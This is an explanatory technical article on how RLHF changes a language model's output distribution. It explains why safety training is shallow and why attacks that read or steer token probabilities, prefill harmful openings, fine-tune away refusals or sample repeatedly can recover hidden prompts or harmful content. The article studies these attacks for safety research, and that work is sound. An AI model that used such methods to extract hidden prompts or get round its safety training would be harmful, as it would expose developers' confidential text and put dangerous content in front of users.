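# Why RLHF blocks text jailbreaks better than attacks on a language model's output probabilities

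## Output probabilities, human feedback and two kinds of attack

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to make them decline certain requests, such as those for dangerous instructions or for confidential text that a company has placed ahead of the user's input. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to withhold. Most jailbreaks depend on what the model writes in reply. Other attacks use the model's output probabilities, and Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Language Model Inversion* that RLHF hinders one such attack less than it hinders text jailbreaks.

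### From text to probabilities and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that it can read and write. Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that much of the research on this subject uses, has 32,000 of them; OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000. Given the text so far, the model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, set out the steps that follow. The model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, which gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary: $\ell = Wh$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

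$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes them add up to 1, which gives the next-token distribution. This distribution depends only on the differences between logits, and it gives every token a probability above zero, however low its logit. Software usually reports the probabilities as their logarithms, called logprobs.

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens shows what such a distribution can give away. Suppose that a bakery and a bank both use this model to answer customers. Each has written a hidden prompt, that is, text that stands before the user's input and that the user does not see. The two hidden prompts differ in a single word, "bakery" or "bank". A customer types a greeting, and the model assigns these probabilities to the first token of its reply:

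| Next token | Bakery's hidden prompt | Bank's hidden prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sorry | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| bread | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| loan | 0.03 | 0.12 |

(In the bakery's column, logits of 3.15, 1.61, 1.39 and 0 would produce these figures.)

Decoding turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so both customers read "Hello" and learn nothing about the hidden prompt from that word. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so about 12 in 100 replies from the bakery would begin with "bread", compared with 3 in 100 from the bank. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

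Developers usually adjust the distribution before sampling from it. Temperature, $T$, divides every logit before the softmax. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature close to zero amounts to greedy decoding, a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a very high one makes all tokens almost equally likely. In the bakery example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Hello" from 0.70 to 0.93, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.48. Top-k truncation keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, a fixed $k$ can let in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and reduce variety when it is flat. Top-p sampling therefore keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold.

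These settings are meant to improve the generated text, but they also affect how well the hidden prompt stays secret. With $k = 2$, the toy model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.82 and "Sorry" 0.18 under both hidden prompts, so the probabilities no longer distinguish the bakery from the bank. With top-p and a threshold of 0.9, the model keeps "bread" as its third token under the bakery's prompt and "loan" under the bank's, which makes the two prompts easier to tell apart than before.

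### How RLHF works

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If a user asks for the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert (2025) uses this example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show why further training is necessary. The standard recipe for this training goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model.

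It begins with instruction tuning. The developer trains the base model on examples of questions with good answers, about 10,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of people preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

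$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

which is a softmax over two scores. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes replies to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself, this process would exploit every flaw in the reward model, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

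$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$, as $\sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.125 for the two columns of the table. Each term is weighted by the token's probability under $P$, so rare tokens usually contribute little to the total.

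This objective rewards the written reply as a whole. It has no term for how much the probabilities reveal about the prompt, and nothing in the procedure suggests that RLHF removes this information, except as a side effect.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same preference pairs and optimises the same objective as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The model that best meets this objective can be written exactly in terms of the reward and the starting model, and DPO uses that relation to train on the pairs directly. It widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies, each measured relative to the starting model. An analysis of attacks on output probabilities can reasonably treat DPO and RLHF together because they share an objective, though Lambert notes that they do not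 always produce the same result in practice.

Developers rarely apply RLHF by itself, which makes its effect hard to isolate. By 2026 the training that follows pretraining could include many rounds of instruction tuning and preference training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the merging of several specialist models into one. Experiments that compare a base model with its chat version therefore measure the combined effect of all the training after pretraining, even for Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, the pair that provided most of the early evidence.

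### Harmful content and hidden prompts

"Jailbreak" can refer to attacks with two rather different goals. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, use it in the more common sense, for attacks that elicit unsafe content. Morris and colleagues use it for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden prompt. In most products the hidden prompt is a system message, the opening instructions in which a developer tells the model what role to play, what the date is or which topics to avoid.

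A hidden prompt is part of the model's input, and every probability the model computes depends on that input. An attacker may therefore be able to work out the prompt from the probabilities without the model ever writing any of it. An attacker who wants harmful instructions, however, needs the model to compose them, and the probabilities for the first token are no substitute for the full instructions. The evidence for the 2023 claim concerns only hidden prompts, so extending the claim to harmful content requires separate evidence.

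Researchers also score the two goals differently. For harmful content, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model produces the withheld content. Wu and colleagues, for instance, tested seven attack methods on 510 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark HarmBench. The rate depends on the person or program judging the replies, because a lenient judge will count more of them as successes.

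A reconstruction of a hidden prompt can be compared with the true prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Reply to customers of a bakery" and the attacker's reconstruction is "Reply to customers of a bank". Exact match, the share of prompts recovered perfectly, counts this as a failure. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of guessed tokens that are in the true prompt and the share of true tokens that are in the guess. If each word is one token, both shares are five out of six and F1 is 0.83. BLEU, a metric first developed for machine translation, compares sequences of one to four words, so it accounts for word order, and is about 0.76 here. Both scores are high even though the guess gets the only informative word wrong. Exact match, by contrast, gives no credit to a paraphrase that reveals everything of value.

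Morris and colleagues also reported cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, but it hardly separates good reconstructions from bad ones. Their jailbreaks against Llama 2 Chat recovered no prompt exactly, yet their average cosine similarity was 80 out of 100. Nazir and colleagues later dropped the measure for this reason.

### Levels of access

What an attacker can do with a distribution depends on how much of it the provider exposes. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

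| Level | What the user receives | What it shows in the bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The reply | "Hello", under greedy decoding |
| A few top logprobs | The reply and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Nothing new with two tokens; the difference with three |
| Full distribution | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | The whole column |
| Weights | The model itself | The whole column, for any prompt the user cares to try |

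Writers on AI auditing use coarser terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and study its outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of its inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including the weights. It classifies sampling probabilities as grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classifies logprobs, logits and control over the sampling algorithm as grey-box. Wu and colleagues, however, classify attacks that use logits as white-box, along with attacks that require the weights. Because the labels vary, a reader comparing results across papers has to check what the attacker had access to.

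Providers have differed in whether they expose output probabilities. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) surveyed interfaces and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo returned the probabilities of the top five tokens, while Anthropic's Claude 2.1 returned none. OpenAI still lists logprobs among the data that developers can request with a reply. Charnock and colleagues point out that offering logprobs helps safety evaluators, who can use them to estimate a model's tendencies directly instead of sampling many replies.

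The levels in the table are also not fully separate. Some interfaces let a user raise or lower a chosen token's logit, a feature called logit bias. Morris and colleagues showed that a user with this feature and enough queries can reconstruct the full probability distribution from text output alone.

### The claim, and three ways to use a distribution

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. They described this attack as "less inhibited by post-pretraining reinforcement learning techniques such as RLHF" than text-based jailbreaks. The inverter still did slightly worse on the chat model than on the base model, and they suggested that RLHF may reduce the information in the probabilities.

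The toy model shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose a customer asks outright for the hidden prompt, and the probabilities before RLHF are those in the first table. Suppose RLHF then raises "Sorry" to 0.90 for both companies and lowers the probabilities of the other three tokens in proportion. Anyone reading the text now sees a refusal nearly every time. In the full distribution, "bread" has fallen to 0.014 and "loan" to 0.0035 at the bakery, with the two figures reversed at the bank. The ratio between them is still four to one, so it still identifies the business. This result depends on the assumption that the other probabilities fall in proportion. Real training could reduce or increase the ratio, and only experiments on real models can show which.

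A text-level attack succeeds only if the model writes the withheld content in its reply. Distribution-level attacks include inversion, in which the attacker reads the output probabilities, and attacks that change those probabilities during generation, for example to steer the model away from a refusal. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* makes the same distinction when it calls returned token probabilities "read access" to the logits and logit bias "write access". Reading the probabilities mainly threatens hidden prompts, whereas changing them can also make the model write harmful content.

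The third way is to sample the distribution many times, which is a borderline case because it needs only text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which is about deciding whether a given model wrote a given text, uses sampling where a provider withholds probabilities. It draws many next tokens for the same context and estimates each token's probability from the share of draws in which it appears. Before RLHF, 100 draws from the toy model would usually be enough to tell the bakery from the bank, since "bread" would appear about 12 times for the bakery and 3 times for the bank. After RLHF the expected counts are 1.4 and 0.35, which are too few to distinguish the two, and the attacker would need about 1,000 draws. Morris and colleagues found that sampling was a slow way to recover a useful distribution from Llama 2 for a similar reason, as much of the information lies in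 tokens that random draws almost never produce.

Repeated sampling can be a text-level or a distribution-level attack, depending on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to identify a hidden prompt can count the first words of many replies. This is a distribution-level attack, because the counts estimate the model's output probabilities, though more slowly than reading them directly, and the model never has to write the prompt. An attacker who wants harmful content is making a text-level attack, because the model does have to write the content, but only once in however many attempts the provider allows. Even if RLHF has cut the chance of a harmful reply to one in a thousand, a few thousand attempts will almost always produce one.

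## How RLHF changes the output distribution

In the bakery example, we assumed that RLHF raises the probability of a refusal and lowers the probabilities of all other replies in proportion. We can test this assumption with a little algebra, which gives the exact distribution that maximises the training objective. Trained models only approximate that distribution, but it shows how RLHF is meant to change the probabilities of replies, including those that people dislike.

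### The distribution that maximises the objective

For a single prompt $x$, the objective from the previous section is a sum over every possible reply $y$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The reward $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

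The denominators are positive, but they do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, produces a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum, $\beta \log Z(x)$, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula using calculus, assuming that $\beta$ is positive and rewards have an upper limit.

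Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief using evidence. The starting model supplies the prior belief about which replies are likely, and $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence. They also explain that without the KL penalty, the best strategy would be to give all the probability to the single reply with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes RLHF reweight the starting model's replies instead of replacing them all with one.

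Reweighting can't reduce a harmful reply's probability to zero. The starting model's softmax gives every reply some probability, and the exponential is positive for any finite reward, so $\pi^*$ also gives every reply some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a formal corollary that the optimum gives every option some probability if the starting model does.

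Prohibiting an output entirely would need a different target distribution. Korbak and colleagues describe one for a dialogue system that must never curse, which sets the probability of every reply containing a curse to zero and rescales the rest. A reward model that returns finite scores cannot produce this target, however low the scores are. Top-k or top-p truncation can still keep a rare token out of the text, but only after the model has computed its distribution.

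### A worked example

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the starting model has three possible replies. It gives the harmful answer with probability 0.40, refuses with probability 0.10 and says something else with probability 0.50. The reward model scores these replies −4, +2 and 0.

With $\beta = 1$, the harmful reply has a weight of $0.40 \times e^{-4}$, or about 0.0073. The refusal has a weight of $0.10 \times e^{2}$, or 0.739, and the other reply keeps its 0.50. The total, $Z$, is 1.246, and dividing by it gives the new probabilities:

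| Reply | Starting model | Reward | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | −4 | 0.59% | 0.00225% |
| Refusal | 10% | +2 | 59.3% | 91.6% |
| Other | 50% | 0 | 40.1% | 8.4% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so the harmful reply drops from about one in 170 replies at $\beta = 1$ to one in 44,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. This difference matters to an attacker who can sample many times. Someone who reads only a handful of replies probably could not tell either model from one that cannot produce the harmful reply.

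Taking logarithms of the formula gives a simple relation between the two models:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

At $\beta = 1$, $\log Z$ is 0.22, so the log-ratio is −4.22 for the harmful reply, 1.78 for the refusal and −0.22 for the other reply. The other reply becomes less likely even though its reward is zero, because the refusal takes some of its share. Since $Z$ is the same for all replies to a prompt, it cancels when one compares two of them:

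$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Two replies with the same reward therefore keep exactly the same relative probabilities. The formula supports the assumption behind the bakery example, as long as the reward model scores both replies equally. If people prefer relevant replies, RLHF might even widen the gap at the bakery, since a reply about bread would get a higher reward there than one about loans. RLHF would narrow the gap if the reward model penalised replies that hint at the hidden prompt, but a developer would have to collect preferences against such replies.

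The example also shows how little the objective depends on rare replies. The starting model scores −1.4 on the objective at $\beta = 1$, and the optimum scores 0.22, a gain of 1.62. Removing the harmful reply from the optimum and rescaling the other probabilities would lower the score by 0.006. Raising the harmful reply's probability to 2%, more than three times its optimal value, would lower the score by about 0.010. Each of these losses is less than 1% of the gain. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to make harmful replies uncommon, but only very weakly toward their exact optimal probability.

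### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula sets the probability of each reply to each prompt separately. A neural network has to produce all these probabilities from one set of parameters, and Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the optimum. They also point out that the reward is only a proxy for what people want. The annotators for InstructGPT, for example, agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons.

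The algorithms add further errors. Fan notes that the usual ones optimise substitutes for the objective and may not reach its optimum. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, identifies two problems. First, the language model keeps changing during training, so its replies drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Second, the software estimates the KL penalty from samples and clips extreme log-ratios to reduce noise, which introduces an error that more data does not remove. Clipping affects the largest changes in probability, such as the log-ratio of −9.8 for the harmful reply at $\beta = 0.5$.

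A model can also learn which reply is best well before its output distribution stops changing. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves, for an idealised form of RLHF, that identifying the best reply is much easier than recovering the full target distribution. The proof assumes, among other things, a clear margin between the best reply and the rest. Under these assumptions, a model using greedy decoding could refuse reliably while the probabilities of the other replies were still changing. This fits the worked example, in which large relative errors in a rare reply's probability hardly affected the score.

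The formula applies to a prompt only if the training has worked for that prompt, and nobody can train on every prompt, so it may not apply to new ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training raises the probability of refusals the model could already produce and is unlikely to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of attack. It bases this view on studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning, so its claim about safety training is an inference.

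*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) offers more direct evidence, though from a model with only about half a billion parameters. The model had learned to reason about safety by imitating a larger one. Its token probabilities were closer on average to those from before this training, as measured by KL divergence, when its replies were unsafe than when they were safe. This training was not RLHF, but the result is what one would expect if safety training left some of the original distribution in place.

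Real training can also narrow the distribution more than the formula implies. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the tendency to concentrate on a single solution as pervasive in reinforcement learning, and connects it with the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising $J$ means minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the replies that the model in training produces. If the model stops producing a reply that $\pi^*$ allows, that reply drops out of the average, and losing it adds little to the divergence (0.006 in the example). If the two distributions were swapped, dropping a reply completely would make the divergence infinite. So although the optimum keeps every reply, a model that doesn't reach the optimum can still collapse.

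*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the diversity of a model's outputs kept falling without the KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some of it but reduced accuracy on the training tasks. Narrowing is often measured by entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out and low when it is concentrated. But *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that entropy also falls when a model moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, without any loss of variety among the right ones.

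These three papers mainly cover reasoning or planning tasks, so they do not show how much RLHF narrows a chat model's replies. Strong narrowing would fit Morris and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF reduces the information in the probabilities.

### Where in a reply the change falls

The formula treats a reply as a unit, but a model produces it token by token, and RLHF changes the distribution more at some tokens than at others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes the distribution mainly at the first few tokens of a reply.

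They measured how far a chat model's next-token distribution had moved from its base model's at each position in a harmful answer. They used the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark that covers 11 categories of harm, and a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a harmful answer to each. At each position, they gave both models the instruction and the answer up to that point, then computed the KL divergence between the models' distributions for the next token. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

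Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar pattern for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence began at about 1.8 and declined to about 0.5, so the later tokens had still changed, but less than the early ones.

Qi and colleagues also tested how much a base model can do with only the start of a refusal. They fixed the first words of its reply, let it write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful replies:

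| Opening words | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions, with no fixed opening, produced harmful replies in 0% and 2.1% of cases, so a five-word opening was enough to make the base models about as safe as the chat models on this test. The base models had already learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could succeed by teaching the model little more than how to begin. The chat models' replies did begin very uniformly. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

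When researchers started a chat model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. Further training could also easily undo the refusals. After six updates on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's output distribution again changed most at the first tokens.

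These behavioural results are stronger evidence of shallow alignment than the KL profile, which also reflects changes in style and format. Bach and colleagues looked at tokens to which the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned a higher probability than the chat model, the slightly older Llama 3 8B Instruct. The most frequent were punctuation, formatting and common words, with little that was explicitly harmful. The number of such tokens fell from 45 at the start of a reply to 35 later on for harmful prompts, and from 30 to 25 for harmless ones. Part of the decline may therefore be unrelated to safety. Text tends to become more predictable as it goes on, which leaves less room for the two models' probabilities to differ.

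The pattern also appears in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in the tokens of a reply over a series of steps and can do so in different orders, not only from left to right. *A2D* (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of LLaDA and found that the KL divergence between them was high in the earliest steps and soon declined, whatever order the model used. The divergence seems to depend on how early the model fills in a token rather than on the token's position in the text.

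### Why later tokens change less

The formula for the optimum also has a version for single tokens. Let $y_{<t}$ be the reply before token $t$ and $y_{\le t}$ the reply up to and including it. Let $V$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the starting model might finish the reply from a given point. Adding up the probabilities of all replies that share an opening gives

$$\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\; \frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

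RLHF raises the probability of a token if replies that contain it at that point tend to get a higher reward than the alternatives. If the opening of a reply already determines the reward, the next token doesn't change $V$, the fraction equals 1, and the optimum matches the starting model exactly from there on. Suppose that in the worked example every harmful reply begins with "Sure", no other reply does, and the reward depends only on the first word. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum lowers the probability of "Sure" from 40% to 0.59%. But after "Sure", the rest of the harmful answer is exactly as likely as it was before RLHF.

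*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a corresponding result for the training process. Training follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the changes to the parameters. Young derives how much each token position contributes to the gradient of expected harm when the training objective combines expected harm with a KL penalty. A position contributes nothing if the choice of token there doesn't affect the expected harm. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing can change the harm score, and concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal response to this kind of objective.

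All positions in a network share the same parameters, so a change aimed at the first tokens can also alter later ones. Young shows that, beyond the harm horizon, these side effects are uncorrelated with harm. They could explain why Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.5 late in the reply. Because of them, divergence at later tokens does not by itself show that a model can recover from a harmful opening. Young proposes to test this by measuring both the divergence and the probability of a return to refusal at each position.

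This argument is weak because it assumes that a reply's opening determines whether the model complies, when a reply can begin with "Sure" and still turn into a refusal. Suppose that 5% of the starting model's replies that begin with "Sure" turn into refusals and receive a reward of +2, while the other 95% receive −4. At $\beta = 1$, the token-level formula then raises the chance of refusal after "Sure" from 5% to about 95%. A model that reached the optimum would therefore recover from most harmful openings, but the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested often failed to do so. The objective alone therefore does not explain shallow alignment in cases like this, and part of the explanation must be how training proceeds.

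Qi and colleagues suggest one such explanation. Once nearly all the model's own replies to harmful requests begin with a refusal, the reward model rarely scores a reply with a harmful opening, so RLHF has few opportunities to teach the model to refuse after starting to comply. Instruction tuning does not make up for this, because people writing example replies have no natural reason to begin with harmful content and then refuse.

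Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer another explanation, which concerns the refusals that training does include. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot fulfill", the base model can already predict much of what follows, so it has little left to learn from the later tokens. When training increases a token's log-probability under the softmax, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This gradient is 0.90 for an opening token with a probability of 10% and 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 99%, so it is 90 times as large for the opening token.

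Their theorem extends this reasoning to a whole training run:

1. It assumes that, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token in the training replies a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. The authors call this property autoregressive consistency.
2. The probabilities at those positions then respond only weakly to changes in the logits. If one squares all the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits and adds them up, the total is below $2\epsilon$.
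3. If the logits in turn respond to the parameters by at most a constant $C$, each later token contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ to the gradient.
4. One training step therefore barely changes the later distributions. The later tokens remain predictable, and the argument applies again to the next step, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$.

After a fixed number of steps, the distributions at later tokens are still within a chosen distance of the base model's. The proof also requires limits on the size of the gradient and on how sharply the probabilities curve as the parameters change, and a learning rate low enough to keep the total update small. The small update partly explains this result, because it limits how far the later distributions can move even if their tokens are less predictable. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds at the early tokens with an update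 this small.

Lyu and colleagues prove the result for DPO and for supervised fine-tuning, which, like instruction tuning, trains on example replies. For DPO, the assumption must hold for both the rejected harmful reply and the preferred refusal. The theorem does not cover the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. DPO has the same optimum as that stage, but the theorem is about the path training takes, which can differ between the two methods. The closest result for a KL-penalised objective like RLHF's is Young's, which rests on different assumptions.

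Lyu and colleagues also checked how predictable the later tokens are. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each successive token. For both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, whereas the theorem assumes values close to 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where the same meaning can be worded in many ways, and present the measurements as evidence only for a "soft" version of their assumption.

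If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the limit in the second step is 1, which every softmax satisfies, so the theorem no longer shows that later tokens contribute less. The simpler calculation gives $1 - p = 0.5$ for a later token, compared with 0.90 for the opening word, a reduction of less than half. An average of 0.5 could still include many tokens that are almost certain and contribute almost nothing. The mechanism probably explains some of the concentration on early tokens, but these measurements do not show that it explains most of it.

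If a model tends to continue whatever its reply has begun, a harmful passage should also redirect it in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting short harmful passages at random points in refusals by Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B, and over 75% of the continuations counted as successful attacks. The criterion was lenient, since it required only that the next 50 tokens contain none of a list of refusal phrases. Even so, the result suggests that a refusal at the start of a reply gives limited protection later in the reply. Some newer training methods, including those in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026), produce changes that extend beyond the first few tokens, so safety training does not have to result in shallow alignment.

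## How far RLHF stops text jailbreaks

A text jailbreak works only if the model begins its reply with something other than a refusal and then writes the withheld content. Suppose that, before safety training, a model starts to comply with a harmful request 90% of the time and completes 80% of the answers it starts, so the attack succeeds 72% of the time. If training lowers the first figure to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, as in an extreme case of shallow alignment, the success rate drops to 0.8%.

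A refusal also gives the attacker little to work with. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as a series of queries, each of which reveals a limited amount of information. Let $T$ be what the attacker wants to find out, such as the content of a hidden prompt, and let $Z$ be what the attacker observes from one query. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the number of bits by which $Z$ reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$ on average. An attacker who accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure then needs about

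$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. If the model returns the same refusal whatever $T$ is, $I$ is zero and no number of queries is enough. In the bakery example, suppose the customer thinks at first that the bakery and the bank are equally likely. One sampled word then gives the customer 0.042 bits of information before RLHF and 0.005 bits after it, so the customer needs more than eight times as many queries.

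Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum for any attacker, but it cannot be one in general. If two businesses are equally likely to have written the prompt, a reply that states which one did carries one bit and is enough to identify it, yet the formula requires seven such replies for an error of 1%. The formula works better as a scaling rule, and their experiments on seven models support that reading. When attackers adapted each query to the earlier replies, the number of queries they needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information per query. They needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the answer's text, and about a hundred if they also saw logits.

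### Harmful replies before and after safety training

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) write in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* that Bai's team found this training also improved performance on almost all language-processing tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, a figure quoted by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) in *Jailbroken*. Both models had safety training, so the figure compares two generations of it. Qi and colleagues' comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 is a better test of RLHF's effect, though the drop from 68.6% to 0% reflects instruction tuning and RLHF together.

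More recent work separates the stages. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They used 440 harmful requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from another, AILuminate, took one reply to each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the final answer gave real help. OLMo 3 has an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the share of answers that the judge considered unsafe, with no provider's filter involved:

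| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

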